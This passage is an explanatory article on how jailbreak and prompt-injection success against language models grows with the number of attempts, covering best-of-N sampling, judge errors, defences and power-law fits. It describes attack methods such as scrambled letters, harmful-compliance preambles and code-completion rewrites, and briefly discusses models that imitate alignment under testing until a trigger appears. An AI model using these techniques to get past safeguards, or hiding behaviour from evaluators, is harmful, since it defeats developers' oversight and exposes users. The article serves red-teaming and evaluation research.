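# How attack success against language models grows with queries and computing power

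## What an attack budget is and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, untrusted text overrides the instructions of whoever set the model up. This text is often in a web page or an email that the model is processing for an unsuspecting user.

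Whether such an attack works depends partly on chance. A model picks each word by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, so the model can refuse an input and then answer the same input a minute later. The attacker can also reword the request and send it again. An attack budget is how many such attempts an attacker can make, and researchers measure how success grows with this budget.

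### Attacker, target and judge

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment as a chain. Given a harmful request, an attacker (a person, a script or another model) writes a prompt, and the target model returns a response. A judge compares the response with the original request and records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. One pass along the chain is an attempt, or query. The judge may be a human reader, a list of refusal phrases, or a language model with grading instructions.

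The requests come from a fixed test set. If the attacker makes one attempt at each, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that end in a 1. If the attacker may make up to N attempts at each, a request counts as broken when any attempt succeeds, and the share broken is ASR@N. Trying N independent variations of a request is called best-of-N sampling.

ASR@N counts requests, not responses. A model can have an ASR@100 of 60% and still refuse more than 99% of the time, because a request counts as broken if just one of its 100 responses is bad. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily published comparisons can mislead when methods are given different numbers of responses. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from drawing 392 responses to each request and grading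 the most promising one, while the 31% came from a single response per request. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time, so the gap between the two figures is weak evidence about which method is better.

Company figures need the same care. Anthropic reports a 1.4% success rate for its internal best-of-N attacker against its browser agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The chart gives sample sizes in attempts, about 2,200 to 3,200 per bar, so the 1.4% is apparently a share of attempts. The share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds could be much higher.

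*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds, so the measured success rate falls as attempts are added. This measure is useful for judging how reliable an attack is, but reliability doesn't matter to an attacker who needs the answer only once.

### At least one success in N attempts

Suppose that a single attempt on a given request succeeds with probability p. This is the per-attempt success probability, averaged over the variations the attack tries. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and p stays put, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The only other possibility is that at least one succeeds:

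P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a test that sends the request once will almost certainly record a refusal. The chance of at least one success is about 9.5% in a hundred attempts, 63% in a thousand (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63), and 95% in three thousand.

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), so the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of successes. When pN is 1, that chance is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, whether p is one in a thousand and the attacker tries a thousand times or p is one in a million and the attacker tries a million times. A developer who makes each attempt ten times less likely to work therefore only makes the attacker try ten times as often for the same chance of success.

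The formula holds for one request, but a test set contains many, some far easier to break than others, so the average success rate on single attempts does not determine ASR@N. Suppose two models both have a 1% success rate on single attempts. On model A, every request has p = 0.01. On model B, one request in a hundred has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0. After 100 attempts per request, ASR@100 is 63% for A and still 1% for B. ASR@N is therefore the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all requests, with each request's own p. Putting the average p into the formula gives too high a figure whenever p differs between requests and N is above 1.

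Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, show how much the formula can overestimate success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. The most likely explanation is that attacks on the easiest cases succeed early and the remaining cases have a much smaller p. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same pattern in the center's attempts to hijack an AI agent into performing five harmful tasks. Average success rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, whereas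 the formula applied to the average would have predicted nearly 100%.

If every request has the same probability p of being broken on each attempt, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. If p varies across requests, the share shrinks more slowly, and in many experiments it follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of the budget cuts it by the same proportion.

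Success over many attempts can depend more on how the success rate varies across prompts than on its average. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to Llama 2 models under 49 different sampling settings and drew 49 responses per prompt under each. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts broken at least once in 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. More randomness lowered the chance of success per attempt for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above, which is enough for someone with 49 tries. For a related reason, the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that random alterations of the text did worse than a rival attack called ADV-LLM on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. In *Best-of-N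 Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% with one plain request to 78% with 10,000 variations.

The elicitation probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled response to that exact prompt shows the behaviour, with only the model's random sampling varying. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, about 20% of the new responses were harmful, so even a prompt that has worked usually fails on the next try. The per-attempt probability can be orders of magnitude lower because it also averages over all the variations that don't work.

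The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not describe an adaptive attacker, who uses the target's earlier responses to choose the next attempt. For such an attacker, p may rise as the search goes on.

The judge's mistakes also affect the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and graded the responses in several ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had the highest success rate of the eight, 96.0%, under a check for refusal phrases, but the lowest, 2.7%, when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses were the request translated back into English.

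Repetition makes this worse, because false alarms accumulate just as real successes do. If each request is tried 100 times, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless responses will wrongly pass at least one response for 63% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each. The refusal-phrase check put the share broken at 100%, the language-model judge at 50%, and the researchers' own informal reading at about 42%. Repeated attempts did break some requests, since the same model had scored zero on single attempts, but by the informal reading, more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase check were false. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this problem by reading every flagged response themselves. That work is slow, which partly explains why experiments with many attempts per request are rarer than they should be.

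### Counting effort

Attempts are the usual unit of effort because they are easy to count and the owner of a hosted model can limit them. A limit on the number of attempts is called a query budget. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists query limits and bans on suspicious users among the possible defences.

Attacks that make the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compare an attack that inserts the request into a ready-made template with one that tests 128 candidate suffixes on the target at every step before it settles on a prompt. Each step is usually counted as one query. They therefore add up the floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps carried out by the target, the judge and any model helping the attacker. A limit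 on that total is a compute budget. FLOPs do not depend on the hardware, and they can be converted into hours and money for a given machine and price. The approach revives an old measure from computer security, the work factor, which is the computational effort an adversary must spend to breach a system. By this measure, a developer can succeed without making a break-in impossible, as long as it takes more effort than it is worth to the people likely to try.

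An attack budget measured in money can be small. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a run with 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o at $9, and the run succeeded on half the requests. For expert testers, the natural unit is hours of work. According to UKTN (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, and in later tests needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. These hours do not convert neatly into attempts or FLOPs, because an expert may send few prompts in an hour and learn something from each.

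Effort also depends on access. With black-box access, the searcher can send inputs and read responses, and perhaps adjust the temperature or see the probabilities the model assigned to its words. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights can be used to compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the odds of a particular reply. The attack with 128 candidates needs these gradients. A developer can always compute them for its own model, but outsiders can do so only when the weights are public. However, NIST notes that prompts found on open models sometimes work on closed ones too.

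### When the developer does the searching

In misuse, the attacker searches for attacks that work, and the developer hardens the model against them. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, and can also use adversarial training, which means collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them.

Developers also search for successful attacks before release, and increasingly after it. This is red teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws, often by an adversary's methods. Hughes and colleagues offer best-of-N sampling as a tool for both attackers and developers, and "searcher" here means whoever is making the attempts. The arithmetic is the same for both, but an attacker can stop at the first success, while a developer who finds a failure can try to fix it. A developer who finds none has to decide how much weight to give that result. If each attempt has a probability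 p = 0.001 of succeeding, a thousand attempts turn up nothing 37% of the time, and a model that passed such a test and then received a million similar inputs would fail about a thousand times. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

So far we have treated the model as a target with fixed weak spots. Safety researchers also worry about an imitator, a model that behaves like a well-aligned one under test but would act otherwise under some condition, called the trigger. An imitator resembles what computer security calls a trojan, a malicious modification that stays dormant until it receives a signal. NIST observes that the signal has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious. An imitator's trigger may not have been planted by anyone, so there may be no saboteur who could be made to reveal it.

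With an imitator, the developer rather than an attacker searches for a single bad response, which the model may be hiding. The formula still applies, but p is an average over the inputs the developer tries. If the trigger is not among them, p is zero for that search however large N becomes, though it may be close to 1 when the trigger appears in use. The effort the search takes depends on how many possible triggers there are to try.

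Developers already publish the results of such searches. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in its Mythos 5 model. Three months later, in the system card for the models that followed, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. A well-aligned model would score low on such an assessment, but so would a model that only imitated alignment, unless some of the attempts reached its trigger.

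## Experiments that repeat an attack many times

Most later work on attack budgets starts from an experiment that Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of requests that a model should refuse, and randomly altered the form of each one. For text, they scrambled letters inside words, changed capitals and swapped the odd character, while keeping the request readable. They sent the altered request to the target model, used GPT-4o to judge the response, and repeated this with a new alteration until GPT-4o flagged a response or they had made 10,000 attempts. The attack needs only black-box access and doesn't use earlier failures to choose later alterations.

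The researchers judged success by reading the flagged responses. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain attempt succeeded for 0.6% of the requests in the set, 100 altered versions of each request succeeded for 41%, and 10,000 succeeded for 78%. The figure for GPT-4o was 89%. The attack succeeded for 52% of requests even on a version of Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", a defence that tries to disrupt a harmful answer as it forms. Similar attacks worked through images and speech, using random fonts and colours or changes of speed and background noise instead of scrambled letters.

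Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current systems would fare. The experiment still matters for the shape of its curve and for its analysis of which parts of the attack made it succeed.

### The curve and its forecasts

When Hughes and colleagues plotted the negative logarithm of the success rate against the number of attempts, with both axes logarithmic, they got nearly straight lines. They therefore fitted the formula

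−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here a sets the level of the curve and b sets how fast extra attempts raise the success rate. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken, so that share approximately follows a power law in the number of attempts, N.

The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was 41.2% after 100 attempts, 62.7% after 1,000 and 78.0% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.887, 0.467 and 0.249. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the logarithm by about 0.53, which makes b about 0.28. If the pattern held, 100,000 attempts per request would succeed on about 88% of the requests, and reaching 99% would take around a billion. The cost of the run, including the judge, rose from about $14 at 100 attempts to about $1,350 at 10,000.

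Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually break any request if this trend continues. The fit is weak evidence for that, because the formula approaches 100% as attempts increase for any positive a and b. A test set with a few unbreakable requests could produce much the same curve over the range they measured. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law.

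A regular curve is most useful if the results of a small test can predict those of a large one. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The forecasts missed by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across all three. This is a good result, but the forecasts extend at most tenfold, and the traffic of a popular model exceeds that of a laboratory test by far more.

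The forecasts were also consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates. The researchers traced part of this to the way they averaged over possible runs. Repeating the experiment would have cost too much, so they used bootstrapping, which simulates new runs by redrawing from the recorded successes and failures. A request that had failed in all 1,000 attempts had no successes to redraw, so it could never succeed in a simulated run.

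They then tried assigning each unbroken request a small assumed probability. The error fell from 3.3 points to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 5.0 to 3.3 for GPT-4o. But with image inputs, the new forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were too high by 32 and 26 points. The forecast depends heavily on the unbroken requests, and a short test provides little information about them. Feng and colleagues later fitted a distribution to the requests' success probabilities.

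### What the extra attempts add

In Best-of-N sampling, both the wording of the request and the model's random choice of words change on every attempt. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unaltered. On the three leading text models, 3.5 to 22 times as many requests succeeded when they were altered as when they were repeated unaltered. Hughes and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all of the model's randomness. Repeating the unaltered request then achieved almost nothing on most models. Altered requests still worked, though their success rate after 10,000 attempts fell by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the gain therefore came from changing the input.

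Successful prompts worked again only about 20% of the time, with rates for text ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models that compared lists of successful and failed prompts could not describe any difference between them. Both results are evidence against the idea that the search finds special wordings that unlock the model. The request mattered more than the wording. Requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. Each random change seems to give the attacker another try with a different chance of success, and how high that chance can get depends largely on the request.

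An attacker can improve those odds before starting to repeat the attack. Hughes and colleagues began each prompt with a long series of examples in which an assistant complied with other harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this preamble alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the test requests. Adding it to random alterations cut the number of attempts needed to reach 74% from 6,000 to 274 (an appendix gives 218). Against Gray Swan's hardened Cygnet system, the basic attack succeeded on 5% of requests, but the rate rose to 67% when the researchers also rewrote the system's standing instructions.

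*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Plain repetition succeeded on 46% of requests after 50 attempts and 65% after 1,000. Adding a suffix optimised using the model's gradients raised the success rate after 50 attempts to 84%. Plain repetition can therefore be slow to catch up with a better prompt, although the count of 50 excludes the computation used to find the suffix.

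The ranking of models or attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Beyer and colleagues tested two models with a standard gradient-based attack. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma looked safer. With 50 responses, Gemma looked less safe, because the rates rose to 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking of two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. A rewriting attack with five separate searches had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for an attack based on a fictional scenario with one response. Allowing the fictional-scenario attack five responses raised its rate to 66%. Cutting the rewriting attack to one search lowered its rate to 16%, although that search could still revise its prompt up to five times.

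### The same number of attempts against different defences

Hughes and colleagues mostly attacked models protected only by their own training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, repeated attacks against models with an added layer of defence. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests for every combination of model, attack and defence. The main attack rewrote each request as a code-completion exercise in a fixed way, so the target received the same text in all 100 attempts at a request.

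One defence, SAGE, has the target model assess a request before answering it, within a single response. The other is a gate in which a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3, reads the prompt and either blocks it or passes it on. On Gemma 2 9B, 99.8% of attempts against SAGE produced nothing harmful, yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 of the 100 requests. Against the gate, a smaller share of attempts produced nothing harmful (95.6%), but the attacker succeeded on only 10 requests.

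SAGE allowed about 23 harmful responses in 10,000, spread over 12 requests, while the gate allowed about 444, concentrated on 10. If every request had carried the average risk, 100 attempts at each would have succeeded on about 21 requests with SAGE and 99 with the gate. The risk was uneven in both cases, but far more so with the gate. A classifier that is given the same prompt 100 times will nearly always return the same verdict, so a request either gets through repeatedly or not at all. SAGE's verdict is part of the model's randomly sampled response, so each attempt gives the attacker another chance at a favourable one.

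The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence is better. When Zhang and colleagues reran an earlier version of the SAGE test on Gemma with a new random seed and different hardware, the number of broken requests fell from 15 to 8, although the success rate per attempt barely changed (0.22% to 0.20%). With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the number of different requests broken depends largely on chance. The comparison does show that the share of attempts stopped can be a poor guide to the number of requests broken.

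Results with the target's temperature set to zero supported this account of SAGE. The number of requests broken fell from 12 to 0 on Gemma and from 59 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B. Without any defence, the same change had a proportionally much smaller effect, reducing the number from 97 to 74 on Gemma and from 96 to 83 on Llama. Results for SelfDefend, a defence that screens requests with a separate model already running at temperature zero, changed less than those for SAGE on both targets. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend screening requests in a separate, deterministic step. They did not measure how much delay this would add or how many harmless requests it would wrongly refuse.

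Another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B separated the effect of the request's form from that of the variety of the prompts. The table shows how many of 100 requests the attack broke after 100 attempts at each.

| What the attacker sent | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, repeated | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Different paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |
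| One code version, repeated | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Different paraphrases, each turned into code | 99 | 74 | 57 |

SAGE failed because the requests were written as code, which raised the number broken from 7 to 67. Also using a different paraphrase on each attempt raised it only to 74, a change small enough to be chance. The code template had a small error in this round, and later runs with a corrected version broke 59 and 61 instead of 67. The gate failed because the paraphrases varied, which raised the number broken from 13 to 57 when the prompts were code. Once the paraphrases varied, turning them into code made little difference.

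Varied prompts give an attacker more chances to get past a classifier than copies of one prompt, because the classifier nearly always makes the same decision on each copy. Zhang and colleagues saw this in the gate's decisions. The gate let through 13.2% of the repeated code prompts and only 2.6% of the prompts with random character changes, but at least one prompt got through for 53 requests with character changes, compared with 14 with code. The target could still refuse prompts that passed the gate. It gave a harmful answer to 16 of the 53 requests with character changes and 13 of the 14 with code.

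Making prompts different from one another helps the attacker only if the differences change something that the particular classifier responds to. Paraphrases and character changes each supplied about 100 distinct prompts per request. Llama Guard 3 let at least one prompt through for 86 requests with paraphrases and 53 with character changes, but a gate built on another classifier, WildGuard, did so for 67 with paraphrases and 93 with character changes.

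A developer can therefore learn only a limited amount from a flat curve. Random character changes succeeded on 89 requests against the undefended Llama model but only 3 under SAGE, while the code version succeeded on 67 under SAGE with the same number of attempts. A developer who had tested only random character changes would have had good reason to trust SAGE, and trying more of them might have done little to correct the mistake.

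A low success rate per attempt can also mislead in the other direction. SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases a prompt several times and takes a vote on the responses, cut the success rate of single code attempts on Llama from 50% to 33%. After 100 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 93 requests with the defence and 95 without it. The experiment favoured the defence, because the defence's internal judge was given the original request in plain language, which a real defender would not have.

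### Judges that raise false alarms

All of these curves depend on the judge, and false alarms distort them most where real successes are rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, about ten in every eleven flagged responses will be false alarms. A search that stops at the first flag will then usually stop at a harmless response.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests automated judges against 6,642 human labels, on responses from four open models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The paper also corrects the attacks' success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In one case, this correction moved best-of-N sampling from the highest success rate among the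 tested attacks to the lowest.

The sample was hard to judge because another automated judge had already flagged every response in it, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result therefore does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all responses. It is still worrying, because the flagged responses determine ASR@N.

One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If a fifth of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, ten flagged responses have an 89% chance of including at least one real success. *The Great Pretender* proposes calling the judge several times on the same prompt and counting a success only if every verdict agrees. This helps when a judge's verdicts vary at random, but not when it makes the same mistake every time. Adding judges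 may not help either, since the human labels showed that judges were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed.

Human checking removed false alarms that would have inflated the success rate in the Hughes experiment, but it could also make the rate too low. The search on a request stopped when the automated judge flagged a response. If a person later rejected that response, the request counted as unbroken, even though most of its 10,000 allowed attempts might not have been made. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this, and warn against reading the flattening as a limit on the attack.

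Zhang and colleagues graded 310,000 responses twice to measure how much the choice of judge mattered. Their main judge was a language model that decided whether a response carried out the harmful task, and the second was WildGuard, which labels harmful content. The two agreed on 87.6% of responses, but small disagreements had a larger effect when attacks were repeated. For character changes against SemanticSmooth on Gemma, the success rate per attempt was 1.9% with the main judge and 18.2% with WildGuard. After 100 attempts, the rates were 41% and 99%. The researchers attribute the gap to WildGuard reacting to the harmful request being repeated in the defence's paraphrases.

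The accuracy of their main judge is also uncertain. It agreed fairly well with one researcher's labels on 100 responses, but those responses came from an earlier project and included none from repeated attacks. The comparisons between defences are therefore more reliable than the absolute percentages.

### Successes of little use

A response can comply with a harmful request without being useful. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the request as a success, even if incomplete, reasoning that fragments can be misused. Zhang and colleagues regraded their successes on a stricter scale, where the top grade required usable specifics such as named materials, quantities or a concrete procedure.

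Of the 67 requests on which the code attack had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B under SAGE, only 24 had at least one response that met this standard. The number fell from 22 to 8 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma. More than half of the successful responses on Llama had placeholders or a restatement of the task where the content should have been. A code-completion exercise encourages this sort of answer, so success counts for other attacks might fall less under the stricter standard.

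Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with optimised prompts. They followed a gradient-based attack step by step and found that it mainly made refusals less common, while compliant answers became little more harmful. An attack can therefore raise its success rate a good deal without making the typical compliant answer more useful to the attacker.

The count of 67 is a reasonable measure of how often SAGE failed to make the model refuse, while the count of 24 is closer to what a person seeking usable instructions would have obtained. About 12% of the successes met the stricter standard, or roughly 57 responses in 10,000 attempts. Because the stricter standard lowers the probability of success on each attempt, more than 100 attempts would probably have raised the count above 24.

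### Attempts that are secretly the same

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in their earlier experiments. Their code attack produced one fixed prompt per request, and they had run the target model at zero temperature with a fixed random seed, which removed the randomness from its choice of words. The 100 attempts were therefore the same attempt repeated, with slight differences from numerical noise in the software. Each response looked normal when read alone, so the researchers discovered the problem only when they counted the distinct prompts they had sent.

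The success rate per attempt still correctly described what one attempt would do, but ASR@100 was invalid because no search had taken place. A safety tester could make the same mistake by recording 100 refusals as strong evidence when they provide little more information than one.

The team raised the temperature to 1 for every attack and reran the whole set. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, and reporting the median. This median was between 0.97 and 1 in their main repaired experiments. A low value can be harmless, because a gate that returns a standard refusal also produces many identical responses. In that case the tester has to check whether the prompts themselves varied.

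## Why success often follows a power law, and when it does not

If each attempt on a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. At p = 0.01, it halves every 69 attempts. But when Hughes and colleagues made ten times as many attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of requests for which every attempt had failed fell by less than half.

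*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this puzzle by reanalysing the attack data alongside an experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which small open models from the Pythia family made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. Success on the maths problems followed the same formula, so the explanation cannot be specific to jailbreaks. For each problem or request plotted separately, failures fell exponentially with more attempts. The slow overall decline must therefore come from averaging over requests that differ in difficulty.

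The separate plots are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers computed each curve using only the number of attempts and successes, and that calculation gives a nearly exponential curve even if the attempts were not independent. But the argument doesn't depend on the plots, because the maths attempts were independent by design.

### How averaging slows the decline

Suppose a test set has three requests, with per-attempt success probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table shows the chance of breaking each request and the average of these chances, which is the expected ASR@N.

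| Attempts per request | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If all three requests had the average probability, 0.037, the success rate would be 31% after ten attempts and 98% after a hundred. With the mixture, the attacker breaks the easy request almost at once and then uses most of the attempts on the other two. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly one more request. Progress slows because the remaining requests are harder than those already broken, even though each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

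After 1,000 attempts, only the hardest request is likely to be unbroken, and from then on the average falls exponentially too. A fourth request with p = 0.0001 would have extended the slow decline to about 10,000 attempts. How long the slow decline lasts depends on how many very hard requests the test set contains.

### The distribution that produces a power law

For a large test set, a density f(p) can stand in for the list of probabilities. It describes how thickly the requests cluster around each value of p. The expected share still unbroken after N attempts is then

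1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

where the integral adds up the contributions of all values of p from 0 to 1. When N is large, a request with p well above 1/N has almost certainly broken and contributes next to nothing. Only the density near zero matters.

Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C × p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). Substituting u = pN gives

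1 − ASR@N ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−pN) dp = C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The last integral doesn't depend on N. It equals Γ(b), the gamma function evaluated at b, so the unbroken share is about C × Γ(b) × N^(−b), which is a power law with exponent b.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the result in both directions. If the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, −log(ASR@N) approaches a power law with exponent b. Conversely, if −log(ASR@N) follows that power law for large N, then under mild conditions the density behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. Whether success follows a power law in attempts therefore depends on the hardest requests in the set, where p is near zero.

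A rough count gives nearly the same answer without the substitution. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below 1/N, which make up a share (C/b) × N^(−b) of all requests. For b between 0 and 1, this estimate is at most 13% too high.

The exponent b describes how quickly the share of requests with p below a given threshold shrinks as that threshold approaches zero. At b = 0.3, half of the requests with p below one in a thousand also have p below one in ten thousand, and half of those have p below one in a hundred thousand. At b = 1, each tenfold reduction in the threshold leaves only a tenth of the requests, because their values of p are spread evenly near zero. A Beta distribution, on which Feng and colleagues based their forecasting method, has this form near zero, and its first parameter is the exponent.

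Schaeffer and colleagues fitted distributions of this kind to the measured probabilities. The fits were good as long as the distribution could stop at a maximum well below 1, often 0.1 or 0.01. They then compared the value of b from the fitted distribution with the slope of the success curve. The two agreed closely for the maths problems and less closely for the attacks. The researchers suspect that the sampling caused the weaker agreement, because the attacks stopped at the first success, so the estimate of p for most requests is based on a single success.

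The theorem does not explain why requests should have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that the designers of test sets aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns such as power laws. If these conjectures are right, b is partly a property of the test set, and an exponent measured on HarmBench may not carry over to the requests that real attackers make. Adding easy requests to a test set would lower the whole curve of failures without changing b, but adding many very hard ones could change b.

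### The cost of halving the failures

Under a power law with exponent b, halving the share of requests still unbroken takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is twice as many at b = 1, four times as many at b = 0.5, and about ten times as many at b = 0.3. At b = 0.3, three successive halvings would take about a thousand times as many attempts. For a single request, by contrast, each halving of the chance that it is still unbroken takes the same number of additional attempts.

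Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.26 and 0.49 to the text attacks. An attacker would have needed about 15 times as many attempts to halve the failures on Gemini 1.5 Pro, nine times on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six times on GPT-4o and four times on GPT-4o mini. On the maths problems, the exponent rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. Halving the failures took about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and between six and seven times as many with the largest.

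When the exponent is small, an attacker who wants to break every request in a list needs a very large number of attempts. A small exponent protects much less against an attacker who needs to break any one request, because the easy ones break early. It also limits how much a developer gains by making every attempt less likely to succeed. At b = 0.3, making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed only doubles the share of requests that remain unbroken.

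### Two measures of failure

The theorem is about −log(ASR@N), which Hughes and colleagues plotted, while the derivation above uses the unbroken share, 1 − ASR@N. The two are nearly equal when success is high, because −log(1 − x) is close to x when x, the unbroken share, is small. They are 0.105 and 0.100 at a success rate of 90%, 0.69 and 0.50 at 50%, and 4.6 and 0.99 at 1%. As success approaches zero, −log(ASR@N) grows without limit, while the unbroken share cannot exceed 1.

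The choice of measure affects whether the exponent looks constant. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR@N) fell with an exponent of about 0.28 from 100 to 1,000 attempts and 0.27 from 1,000 to 10,000, which looks like a steady power law. Over the same two ranges, the unbroken share (1 − ASR@N) fell with exponents of 0.20 and 0.23, so its curve steepened slightly.

A straight line at low success rates is also weak evidence for the theory. The theorem describes what happens after many attempts, when most requests have succeeded at least once. If success rises from 1% to 5%, the hardest requests have barely affected the average, so we can infer little about the density near zero from a straight line over that range.

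### When the hard requests run out

Llama 3 8B was the exception in the attack data. Its success rate rose faster than any power law would allow, although each request on its own still followed an exponential. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack broke every request within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the average down. (This presumably counts flags from the automated judge, since human checking left some requests unbroken.)

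The three-request example behaves the same way after 1,000 attempts. Success on a test set with no request whose p is below 0.001 will look like a power law for a while and then improve exponentially. The exception therefore fits the theory, but the shortage of hard requests still needs an explanation. The model might be weak enough that the attack has a reasonable chance on every request anyone could send, or the 159 requests in the set might not include the hardest ones. Two papers from 2026 give different answers for other models.

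### An exponential term under strong attacks

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. They attacked Llama and OLMo models, all open, using injected text that an automated method had optimised to make the target comply, and then sampled repeatedly. Without the injected text, or with a weak version of it, failures followed a power law. With a strong version, they fell roughly as

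1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

Here ν plays the part of b, and μ sets the speed of an additional exponential decline.

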